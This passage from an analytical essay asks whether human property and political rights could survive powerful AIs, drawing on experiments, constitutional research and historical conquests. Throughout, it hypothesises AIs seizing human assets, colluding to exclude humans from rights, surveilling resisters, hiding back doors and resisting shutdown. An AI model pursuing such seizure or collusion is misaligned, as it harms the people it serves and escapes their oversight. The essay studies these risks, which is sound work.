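In an earlier experiment used for comparison, strangers met in new groups every round, so nobody could build up a record with anyone else. In the later rounds, rulers committed a breach 92.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 79.8 per cent when groups changed every eight rounds and 67.4 per cent when the same three students stayed together for all 50 rounds.

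In another version, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the group on an eight, so a group had a seven in eight chance of continuing. This is like a discount factor of 0.875. Weingast's solution needs only 0.25, so Anna and Beth could have deterred every breach. The rulers still committed a breach 87.9 per cent of the time, which was not statistically different from the rate among strangers.

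Rulers soon learned to rob one citizen at a time. In the first ten rounds, citizens defeated 69 per cent of attempts to rob both of them. After that, 95.5 per cent of breaches had a single victim. Rulers also punished citizens who refused the bribe. In nine of the eight-round groups where breaches became routine, only the bribed citizen resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the ruler then made her the victim.

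Cason and Mui tested how much this threat mattered by shuffling the citizens' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted. Bribed citizens then resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, up from 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. The rate of joint resistance was then almost the 25 per cent at which a ruler no longer gains from a breach in a single round.

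Private messages between citizens also reduced breaches. In some sessions each citizen could tell the other, unseen by the ruler, whether she intended to resist, though she did not have to keep her word. The breach rate fell from 92.5 to 75.3 per cent among strangers, and from 67.4 to below 45 per cent in groups that stayed together. The bribed citizen's message mattered most. When both citizens said they would resist, they did so together 48 to 70 per cent of the time, but when the bribed citizen did not promise to resist, joint resistance never exceeded 4 per cent.

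If people cared only about their own payoffs, Beth's promise would be worthless in a single round. Cason and Mui think it works because some people dislike the ruler's conduct enough to give up money to stop it, and a message lets them find each other. Anna can learn from a written constitution that she has been wronged, but not whether Beth is one of these people. The experiments did not include a written rule, so they give more support to the claim that coordination restrains rulers than to the claim that a text can produce that coordination.

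*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports a later experiment in which a group made each decision instead of one person. The rates of breach and resistance were the same, and messages helped again.

All these citizens could defeat the ruler by acting together, as in case 1, where humans can still do serious harm, yet they suffered breaches in many rounds. An AI that ran the telephone and computer networks could also read people's messages and identify whoever refused a bribe. Cason and Mui note that human rulers have the same reason to watch their subjects, and cite a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. Surveillance could therefore reduce the cost of retaliation, R, well before people lost the physical means to retaliate.

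### A right to overthrow the elite

Almost a fifth of written constitutions give people an explicit right to resist their government. Supporters of this right argue that the threat of overthrow makes elites behave. In *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?* (2020), Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen tested that argument with 63 groups of six students in Bonn.

A lottery ranked the six players from a to f. In each round, the computer sorted them into pairs, and each player chose red or blue. If the two chose different colours, the one who chose red earned 10 and the other 1. Otherwise both earned nothing. The screen recommended red to the higher-ranked player in each pair. If everyone followed the recommendation, the top player would earn 10 a round and the bottom player 1.

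In half the groups, players could overthrow this order, because the computer redrew the ranks whenever all three pairs earned nothing in the same round. The three lowest-ranked players could expect to gain from a redraw, since they earned at most 4.6 a round and the average across ranks was 5.5. In some groups, players could also give away part of their earnings after each round, so high-ranked players could buy off the others. The table shows in how many of the 50 rounds, on average, all three pairs earned nothing.

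| | No overthrow possible | Overthrow possible |
|---|---|---|
| **No gifts allowed** | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| **Gifts allowed** | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Gifts made the order much more stable. But the threat of overthrow did not lead high-ranked players to give more. In 93 per cent of the groups that had both gifts and overthrows, the original elite lost its position at least once. Players who began in the top three ranks earned about 4 a round at first. Their earnings rose to about 4.9 where overthrow was impossible and fell to about 3.4 where it was possible. The lower ranks did not gain what the elite had lost.

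Some groups settled down after early overthrows. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues found that the new high-ranked players in these groups had been generous before they rose, so they had not learned from their predecessors' mistakes. The overthrows helped by eventually putting generous people at the top. If this holds outside the laboratory, the ability to remove rulers may protect people even when the threat of removal does not change how rulers behave.

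AI rulers might predict revolts better than students do, and so prevent more of them while giving people only as much as that takes. In this experiment, a high-ranked player earned nothing unless someone of lower rank cooperated, but an AI ruler that could earn its 10 alone would lose nothing if the lower ranks disobeyed.

### Rights on paper and in practice

Many governments break rights that their own constitutions promise. David Law and Mila Versteeg measured this in *Sham Constitutions* (2013) by comparing what each country's constitution promised with what its government did, covering personal integrity rights, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Law described the method in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012).

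Countries that promised many rights and upheld few of them scored worst. Sudan came last, just behind Zimbabwe. A Ugandan law lecturer had called his country's 1995 constitution "an elaborate farce", yet Uganda was not among the 25 worst.

The ranking measures broken promises, not how badly a government treats people. A government that promises ten rights and upholds four breaks six promises, while one that promises two and ignores both breaks only two, even if its people are worse off. The second could improve its score by deleting both rights from its constitution. The ranking shows that rights can remain in a constitution without protecting anyone, but not what would have happened if the constitutions had never included them.

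In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg compared six political rights across countries. They found that constitutional protection was linked to greater government respect for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as parties, trade unions and churches. They found no such link for rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech. They argue that organisations have their own reasons to defend the rights that let them exist, and the members and money to do so. Countries with strong unions may also be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, so constitutional protection may not explain all of the difference.

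This finding supports Weingast's argument that people need to act together. It suggests that the retired teacher in the example society would be better placed in a shareholders' association that watched every company's payments than with the same legal claim alone. But a trade union would lose its main weapon, the strike, if nobody needed its members' work. A party or church could still organise people, but it would need some other way to punish a breach.

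Treaties show a similar split between promises and enforcement. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) found that governments often ratify human rights treaties as "window dressing" and sometimes treat people worse afterwards. Yet the growing worldwide acceptance of human rights improved governments' behavior by strengthening international campaigning groups. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this combination a "paradox of empty promises".

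Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reviewed the wider debate in *Justice Lost*. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in 2002 that human rights treaties do little to improve behaviour. Beth Simmons later found that they matter most in countries that have experienced democratic accountability and refuse to let their governments turn back. In both studies that found benefits, people outside the government took up the promise, as Soviet dissidents and their foreign allies did with the Helsinki Accords. A promise to humans in a world run by AIs would need similar supporters with influence over the AIs.

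### Whether small forces deter large ones

*The Truth About Tripwires*, by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, disputes Schelling's view that the West Berlin garrison deterred an attack. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin. In 1961 Soviet and East German officials discussed closing the border and whether they could deter the Western powers from responding. The garrison may therefore have deterred nothing. Similarly, the teacher's dividend might arrive for thirty years only because no AI wanted the money.

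Korea is a better test of Reiter and Poast's argument, because an attacker did consider invading. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South in March 1949, Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim put the number at up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the plan in April 1950, but insisted that the war be too quick for the Americans to respond.

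Reiter and Poast accept that the troop cuts alone do not explain his decision. Some historians have stressed a January 1950 speech in which the American secretary of state seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a smokescreen. They also argue that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914, but that is a guess.

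They think small forces fail to deter attacks for two reasons. First, deaths do not reliably make a government fight. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt did not retaliate. Second, attackers may hope for a fait accompli, a conquest so quick that the defender would have to fight a harder war to reverse it.

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Chicago, takes the opposite view, arguing that a small force commits the defender to respond because nationalism makes its losses hard to ignore. Attackers can still underestimate the response. War on the Rocks' *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* says that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly expected the American or British public to want peace. Their victims got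 help only after being attacked.

The risk of a fait accompli may matter most for human rights. An AI system that ran the land register, the banks and the police could replace every person's land title in an afternoon. Anyone who objected would then have to reverse a completed change against a stronger opponent. By Reiter and Poast's reasoning, people would be safer if they already controlled something the AI needed to complete the breach. For example, engineers who had to approve each change to the register by hand would offer better protection than a promise to protest later.

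### What a superintelligence might still want from people

Some economists think people would have leverage even against a much stronger AI. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that does not value human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. He asks whether it would buy the zinc or steal it and then weakens the humans' position step by step.

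At first, humans can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity or computing power. The threat is believable only if punishing a theft would harm them less than tolerating it. Suppose a theft would do people 10 units of harm. If punishing it would do them 4 units of harm, they would punish it, so the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. If punishing it would do them 12, they would let the theft pass, and the AI would steal the zinc.

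The AI might also steal in small amounts. Suppose it took 3 units a year and people would lose 4 by punishing it. They would lose more by punishing any one theft than by allowing it, but after ten years of allowing it they would have lost 30. Punishing the first theft would be better if this stopped the later ones. A clear legal limit could help by getting people to treat the first small theft as the start of a series.

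Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People can move to a rival that takes less from them, and bring some of their zinc production with them. Suppose the AI can take 10 this year, after which enough people leave that it gets only 2 in each later year. Or it can take 6 every year and give people a reason to stay. With a discount factor δ, it prefers the steady 6 if

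6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, for example, the steady income is worth 60 to the AI and the seizure is worth 28. Thompson's general condition for holding back is δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where S is what the AI can seize at once, s is its yearly income after the seizure and T is its yearly income if it holds back.

The same condition applies if there is only one AI and people have nowhere else to go. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce zinc, so its later income falls. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' prosperity and will tax them instead of taking everything. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could back itself up and last indefinitely. Some researchers propose building AIs that care only about the near future, because they would have less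 reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns against this because he thinks powerful AIs of this kind would have more reason to steal.

Finally, he considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything from people. People can produce just enough zinc to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. This model draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose the zinc would be worth 5 to the AI when it arrived, and ignoring people is worth 3 to it now. The AI will pay in advance if it values a later unit at three-fifths or more of a present one.

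Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly threaten punishment, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient.

The outcomes Thompson calls better would still violate most human rights. In the versions with rivals or a single ruler, once people can no longer punish the AI, it takes part of their output every year because that is always more profitable than buying it. Thompson says the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient owner might provide food, health care and education, but only as far as they raised production. The teacher could avoid destitution in such a world but still lose her shares and her vote.

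One part of the model is closer to a real right. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more. An AI might likewise commit itself to a fixed tax rate, or to a fair procedure before it took anything, if people then produced enough extra zinc to make up for what it gave up. It would keep such limits only while it profited from the extra production.

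### If human output becomes worthless

The critics think AIs will eventually have no use for what people produce, a possibility Thompson's conclusion leaves out. If they are right, an AI would lose nothing when people moved to a rival. It would have no future output to protect by taxing people gently, and it would not pay in advance for goods it did not want. Three of his four protections would fail, including the one that depends on patience.

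Punishment would be people's only remaining leverage, because it depends on what they can damage or cut off. They might be able to shut down a power station even if nobody wanted to buy anything they made. They could also benefit if other powerful parties punished the AI for them, but Thompson does not model that.

The protection that comes from the AI's patience would weaken before human output became worthless, because people also own things they made or bought in the past. Suppose the AI could still take 6 a year in tax, or seize everything and get 2 a year afterwards. If people had no savings, seizing everything would bring in 10 at once, as before, and the AI would hold back if δ were at least 0.5. If they had savings worth 20, seizure would bring in 30, and the AI would hold back only if δ were above about 0.86. With savings of 200, the threshold would be about 0.98.

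So the more people rely on wealth instead of work, the more patient an AI has to be to leave that wealth alone. In the example society, people rely almost entirely on wealth. The teacher's shares get their value from power stations that AIs run. Those stations would produce just as much electricity if she lost her shares, so Thompson's argument about future output gives the AIs no reason to leave her shares alone.

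Thompson replies that a superintelligence would still want human zinc because its own effort would be more valuable elsewhere. This is Salib and Goldstein's comparative advantage argument, so Kulveit's objection that an AI could cheaply copy itself to do the extra work also applies here.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them in pursuing its own goals, perhaps by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm if both sides could easily agree on terms and enforce them. But people would have to own something the AI wanted, and an AI too strong for them to punish could take it.

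### Weak groups that can still do damage

People do not have to win a war to punish a breach. Reiter and Poast point to attacks on American peacekeeping troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. The deaths did not lead the public to demand a larger intervention, and the United States eventually withdrew from both places. Its opponents were far weaker, but it had little to gain by staying, so fairly small losses were enough to make it leave. North Vietnam was also willing to fight a long war with heavy losses even though the United States had troops in the South.

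Even an AI that was certain to win a fight might respect a right if people could first destroy chip factories or power lines worth more to it than what it would gain from the breach. This is the best reason to doubt that R would fall to zero soon after AIs became stronger than humans.

Democratic governments withdraw from conflicts partly because voters stop tolerating deaths, which limits the comparison with AI. An AI might treat a destroyed machine as only a repair expense, and it could move its most valuable equipment out of people's reach. The comparison therefore applies best while AIs still depend on equipment that people can reach and that is slow to replace.

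Thompson's condition for a believable punishment also applies to sabotage. People who destroyed the electricity grid would lose their own heating, water and hospitals, and might face retaliation. They could believably threaten this to avoid starvation, but hardly to recover one person's dividend. The threat of sabotage would therefore protect people's lives better than their shares. To protect smaller rights, they would need a punishment that harms them less, such as cutting power to a single data centre without losing their own supply.

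## Whether the strong can exclude humans and keep rights for themselves

Once people can no longer damage or withhold anything AIs want, human rights depend on other powerful parties objecting to violations. Grace and Assadi expect AIs to object because each of them could be next. That fear protects people only if AIs believe that robbing humans would put their own property at risk. If AIs could agree on a rule that excluded humans but kept every AI's property secure, P, the reaction of other powerful parties, could fall to zero even with hundreds of AIs sharing power.

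Assadi considers three rules that would exclude humans from property rights. Property might belong only to one superintelligence, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only to AIs. In their conversation on AXRP, Filan added a fourth, under which only those who still do useful work keep their property. For any of these rules to work, AIs would have to be able to agree on it, and those it protects would have to trust that it would not later change to exclude them too.

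### One owner

Assadi replies to the first rule that a single all-powerful AI is unlikely. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of AI systems that improve their own software. Its key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

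Assadi puts the chance that r is above 1 for recent AI at about a half, but calls the evidence weak. The most reliable estimate of r, from the development of the chess program Stockfish, was the lowest. Overall, he puts the chance of a runaway process at only 5 to 10 per cent, because of the limits on chips and data described earlier. He says AIs that generated all their own data could learn more about chess but not about geography.

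The estimate covers only a sudden breakaway. A single owner could also emerge slowly if the leading AIs pooled their power in a joint successor, which depends on how far they could trust one another.

### Those who can trust one another

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI that robbed humans would probably not lose its partners among other AIs. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief. In the same way, AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradicting themselves.

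The comparison works because honest people take eggs too, so the man's neighbours learn nothing about his honesty from seeing him do it. Suppose one AI in ten would cheat another AI, and all the cheats would also rob humans. If a third of the honest AIs would rob humans too, an AI that has robbed humans has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent, chance of being a cheat. If all the honest AIs would rob humans, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a partner gains 20 from an honest deal and loses 100 if cheated. It will deal with an AI that has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, but not with one that has a 25 per cent chance.

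Whether an AI loses partners by robbing humans therefore depends on how common such robbery already is. If otherwise honest AIs seldom do it, the robber loses business, which helps keep robbery rare, but if they all do it, nobody has a reason to avoid the robber. AIs that began work under human law would start in a world where taking the teacher's shares counts as theft. That could change if many AIs joined in one large seizure, or if parliament passed a law legalizing it.

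Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs may not need to judge one another by their conduct. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that represents them both. People could not take part because they would lack the skill to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

In the same example, suppose an inspection catches 19 cheats out of 20 and never fails an honest AI. An AI that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being a cheat, or about 1.6 per cent if it has robbed humans. Its partners will still deal with it at the higher risk, so even an imperfect inspection can remove most of the penalty for robbing humans.

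Assadi replies that inspection may be much worse than that. Even rational parties can fail to make deals because each may hide what it knows, or because of the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, and more intelligence removes neither obstacle. AIs could share their source code, but a neural network is opaque even to itself. Assadi compares it to a brain rather than to software whose behaviour anyone can prove. One side might hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to check it at all.

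This last difficulty matters for humans because it could put weaker AIs in the same position as people. An AI that cannot inspect the strongest ones has to judge them by what they do, including how they treat others who cannot inspect them. If weaker AIs do much of the economy's work, the strongest AIs could lose a lot by being distrusted.

Filan was less sure that AIs would be so hard to read. Researchers can log an AI's training data and examine all its neurons, which both men agreed is easier than studying a human brain. Filan also expected AIs to develop ways of cooperating that people could not follow, as ants cannot follow a contract. His clearest example was running accurate simulations of a possible partner. Assadi thought such simulations would be very useful for checking whether a business partner would commit fraud, but he thought they might also work on people, at a higher cost.

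Grace argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and that people don't trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them. That obstacle doesn't apply to AIs, which can talk to people. Assadi adds that Amazon's legal and software systems are far beyond those of a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet Amazon does not seize his stock. In his view, people keep the kinds of property they can understand even when others use more complicated kinds, provided both sides began under the same property system.

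The example of Amazon is weaker evidence about AIs than it seems, because Amazon does not run the police or the courts and would have to answer to them if it robbed the ice cream seller. The seller is also a voter and a potential customer or employee of Amazon. The comparison shows that a gap in sophistication does not by itself lead to robbery, but not what Amazon would do if it also controlled the law.

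### Those who still do useful work

Filan thought this was a natural place for AIs to stop, but Assadi answered that AIs grow obsolete too. He compared the rule to "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which is a bad rule for anyone who plans to retire. He added that even an AI that felt safe might depend on others that did not, such as its employees and trading partners.

An experiment on collective robbery gives some support to Filan. Hugh-Jones and Perroni (2017), in *The logic of costly punishment reversed*, started from the observation that a group can profit by punishing someone if it takes the victim's property. In their model, at least M people must pick the same victim for a seizure to succeed. The victim loses f, conflict destroys l, and the T people who joined in share the rest. Joining costs each of them k, so a seizure can pay only if

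(f − l)/M ≥ k.

When M is above 1, the members have to agree on a target. Everyone leaving everyone else alone is always an equilibrium. If a seizure is profitable, robbing almost anybody is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs do not determine who gets robbed. Hugh-Jones and Perroni expected people to settle on whoever stood out.

They tested this with 712 people at two British universities, in groups of four that in most versions stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 50 units and chose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.4 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.35 for each unit contributed. Players then received another 50 units and could each name one other player to rob. If enough of them named the same person, that person lost 50 units and the robbers shared 45. The table shows the results for different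 numbers of robbers needed.

| Players needed for a seizure | Seizures per group over 20 rounds | Chance of losing 50: sole lowest contributor | Tied for lowest | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9 | 81% | 68% | 65% |
| 2 | 15.7 | 84% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 70% | 6% | 1% |

Making robbery harder to organise protected nearly everybody except the lowest contributor. In groups where a robbery took three players, that person was robbed in most rounds that had a single lowest contributor, and the players above were almost never robbed. This pattern held for 20 rounds, the opposite of what Assadi's argument would suggest. In an economy that AIs run, people would always be the lowest contributors.

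But players in the laboratory could contribute more to the common fund to avoid being robbed, and those robbed by three others did so in the next round. An AI cannot choose to avoid becoming obsolete, so it has more reason than these students to worry about a rule against the unproductive. The players also seem to have needed a reason to pick somebody. Without a common fund, they had nothing to blame anyone for, and the average group made 2.7 seizures in 20 rounds, compared with 9.6 when there was a fund.

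### Only AIs

A line between humans and AIs avoids the weakness that Assadi found in Filan's line, because an AI can become obsolete but cannot become human. AIs could therefore promise to respect the savings of obsolete AIs while taking everything humans own, and expect that nobody would ever apply the rule for humans to them.

Assadi doubts that AIs would see humans versus AIs as the natural division. The world has many obvious divisions, and most don't lead to war, let alone a war of extermination. He attributes most wars of extermination to irrational ideology, or to groups that built up a deterrent and then used it to keep their threats credible. He thinks mixed alliances of people and AIs are as likely as a single alliance of AIs, at least until people are obsolete. After that, he expects AIs to form alliances against other AIs. He also thinks that a law denying rights to AIs would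 itself divide them from humans.

Assadi pointed out that present AIs do not have an alien culture, and he found the values of most frontier models closer to his own than the average person's were. Filan replied that the warmth of one company's model, Claude, is weak evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi called this a fair point about the values of future AIs, and said that ideologies resembling nationalism could arise among AIs.

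In the classic minimal-group experiments, researchers assign people at random to Group A or Group B and ask them to divide resources between two others. People often favour the member of their own group, although the groups are meaningless and they know nothing else about either person. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) takes these experiments as the starting point for its study of bias in agents built on language models.

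Hugh-Jones and Perroni looked for a similar effect in robbery. They gave each player a purple or green label at random, told everyone so, and in some groups gave one player a different colour from the other three. In the main version of the experiment, the odd one out suffered about as many seizures as the others, an average of 1.69 compared with 1.62. Groups used the label only to choose between players who had tied for the lowest contribution.

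The mark mattered more in two other versions. In one, the groups spent ten rounds on seizures alone before the common fund began. Over the next ten, the odd one out lost 50 units in 22 per cent of rounds and the others in 2 per cent. In the other version, the players joined a new group every round, and the figures were 20 and 7 per cent. When the experimenters blurred the reports of who had contributed what, the figures were 7 and 5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. So a meaningless mark did not make someone a target by itself, but it could do so among people who had robbed each other before or had no history together.

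The players with the odd colour also responded differently in the version that began with seizures alone and in the one with blurred reports. After a seizure they raised their contributions by less than the others did, or not at all, so taking their money did little to make them more cooperative. Hugh-Jones and Perroni suggest that these players may have expected to lose their money whatever they did, or resented unfair treatment.

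### Why a clear boundary makes robbery look safe

Grace warned that a clear boundary could weaken the law's protection, which relies on the difficulty of recruiting allies in secret. Such a boundary makes recruiting less necessary, because if everyone on one side expects the rest of that side to join in, they can all act without being asked.

A sharp division also reduces the fear of further robberies. If robbers stop at an obvious boundary and no other boundary like it exists, the robbery looks like a special case. In the earlier example, an AI would refuse to join a robbery that raised its own risk of losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. It would stay out if a robbery without a clear boundary raised that risk by 5 points, but would join if a clear boundary cut the increase to 1 point.

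Grace therefore thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and mixtures of robot and human, linked by trade and friendship. She thought it would be terrible to give humans and robots different laws, or have them live under separate systems like foreign nations.

Her advice shows that some of the teacher's rights are easier than others to remove without harming AIs. If AIs also own shares in the electricity company, an AI that wants to stop paying only the human shareholders has to pick them out from the register. If some of the shares belong to funds with both human and AI investors, it cannot do this without also hurting AIs. But in the example society only humans elect parliament and hold its veto over force, so abolishing those rights would take nothing from any AI. Laws that reserve land or income for humans would have the same weakness, even though they would be meant to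 protect people.

The California Gold Rush, which Hadfield and Weingast cite as a success for law without a state, shows what can happen to a minority in such a system. Hugh-Jones and Perroni describe how miners who arrived from 1849, before the territory had a police force, met to set rules and allocate claims. Anyone who violated another miner's claim could expect others to stop respecting his own. This prevented a war of all against all, but it also gave miners a reason to accuse others falsely and take their claims.

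Latin American, French and Chinese miners were frequent targets. In the "Chilean war" of 1849, Chileans returned for the winter to diggings they had worked earlier and found Anglo-American miners there. The Anglo-Americans called a meeting and adopted rules, the first of which barred foreigners from the mines. According to an Argentinian miner, a party of Americans drank coffee in the Chileans' camp while quietly taking the Chileans' weapons, then marched them before a judge, who extorted 150 ounces of gold. A battle followed, and three of the Chileans were hanged. The Chileans had their own judge, so both sides could claim to be enforcing the law.

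A study of 25 early mining camps, which Hugh-Jones and Perroni cite, found that camps with a single ethnic group were more likely to enforce property rights successfully. This could mean that robbing the minority made everyone's property less secure, as Assadi would predict. But miners with different languages and customs may also have found it harder to agree on rules, which was the study's own explanation.

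### Why AIs might fail to agree on a new line

If AIs robbed humans, they would have to decide how to divide what they took. One group might want to divide the teacher's shares equally among AIs, while another might want to give them to whoever manages the company. Focal points help people choose between equally good outcomes, but they may help much less when the outcomes favour different parties.

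*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this with matching games. In one, each player imagined a partner from the University of Chicago and chose a Chicago skyscraper to go to. Players often met at the more prominent skyscraper when both earned the same wherever they met. When each place paid one player very slightly more than the other, prominence lost much of its effect. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some of these games a payoff difference of 2 per cent was enough to make players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

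Later experiments suggest a less extreme conclusion. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) asked players to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice. In one game with a conflict of interest, matching on red paid one player £11 and the other £10, while matching on a particular white slice reversed these payments. Red stood out more when the pie had 11 slices than when it had two, and players chose it about 20 per cent more often. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes helped players match on the prominent choice only when both earned the same from it.

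Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and colleagues that is closer to the position of two AIs that each want a register in their own favour. Two players had to choose the same option from three, which paid them 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. The even split was neither player's favourite, but 69 per cent of players chose it. When the third option paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6 per cent chose it.

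The old human land register could serve as that even split, because it favours neither AI. On these numbers, it would attract AIs only while keeping it left neither of them worse off than accepting the rival's register would. Human titles to a small share of an AI economy might meet this condition, but titles to most of the land probably would not.

If AIs fail to agree on a new register, they still have the old one, whereas the players in these experiments earned nothing when they failed to match. Disagreement among AIs therefore helps people keep their titles, as long as the old register stays in force by default. It would not help if the AIs fought over the land instead, or found a simple rule for sharing it. Isoni and colleagues note that conflict does less harm to coordination when players claim particular objects and each can see which ones are closer to them. AIs might settle on taking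 whatever they already managed, in which case the teacher's shares would go to the system that runs the electricity company.

### Conquerors who left owners in place

Assadi thinks writers on AI risk exaggerate how often conquerors take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles under British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. By Assadi's account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

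These conquerors had practical reasons for restraint. Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals partly because people already recognised them as rulers, which made Mexico easier to govern. The Mongols wanted taxes. Thompson's patient ruler similarly leaves people enough to keep them producing. Such reasons depend on conquered people who work and obey, so they would give little protection to people who live on dividends from companies that AIs run.

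### Cherokee removal and Tasmania

A better test is a case where the strong took nearly everything from a marked group and still held their own property securely. Assadi discusses two such cases.

President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up European-style farming, which would need far less land than hunting, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls semi-coerced sales. The Cherokees adopted this farming and a government resembling the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the United States abandoned its treaties and set out to remove the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even by the standards of self-interest, because it gave other Native nations good reason not to trust American promises, which made the later wars in the West longer and more costly. He blames Jackson's racism and the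 government's failure to keep settlers out.

The fear of being next was therefore real, but it spread mainly among other Native nations. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and the winners had no reason to expect that the state would treat them as it had treated the Cherokees. Cotton planters gained new land, so many supporters of removal profited from it, even if the country as a whole did not. These profits, the racism that Assadi stresses and the ambitions of the southern states reinforced one another, and historians disagree about how much each mattered.

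The case also weakens Assadi's view that sharing a system of property would protect people. The Cherokees farmed, signed treaties and took their claims to American courts. Many white Americans opposed removal, but the House of Representatives passed the Removal Act of 1830 by 102 votes to 97. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and Georgia ignored the ruling. Soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokees in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died. The Cherokees had adopted American institutions but remained a separate nation with separate laws, the kind of division that Grace warned against.

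Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. The island had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years, and its small population had lost many technologies. He says the British could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting in the early nineteenth century, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where disease killed many more. He concludes that people are in most danger when they suddenly meet a powerful and sharply separate society, but he expects AIs to arrive gradually.

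Historians dispute parts of this account. In 1846 Aboriginal people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had freely given up their country under an agreement with the colony's governor and had not been prisoners. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that the fighting did end through negotiation. If he is right, the British could negotiate, but broke their word once the Tasmanians had left their land and could no longer fight. The Tasmanians' descendants, many of them from Aboriginal women whom seal hunters took to nearby islands, also reject Assadi's description of the Tasmanians as basically extinct.

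The settlers' own property titles stayed secure in Tasmania too. Both cases show that owners can rob a marked group for decades without coming to fear for their own property, even when many owners share power. They do not show how often this happens, because Assadi and his critics chose these cases for their severity, and nobody has counted the weak minorities whose neighbours left them alone.

The line between those who have rights and those who don't can also move. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, whom he defined by religion. The Nazis defined them by descent, and Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. A line between humans and AIs could be just as uncertain if some people had merged with machines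 or existed as digital copies, and those near it would have reason to defend the teacher's rights. An AI with no human part or origin would have much less to fear from the line moving.

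## Whether people would notice a breach and agree that it was one

Beth helps Anna, and Assadi's AIs defend a neighbour's property, only if they can see that someone has broken a rule. A right works as a tripwire when a breach happens in public and nearly everyone agrees that it is one. South Korea's limit on martial law worked this way in December 2024.

### One night in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. The army then issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a "similar national emergency", but obliges the president to lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members ask for this. The Assembly has 300 members, so lifting martial law required 151 votes.

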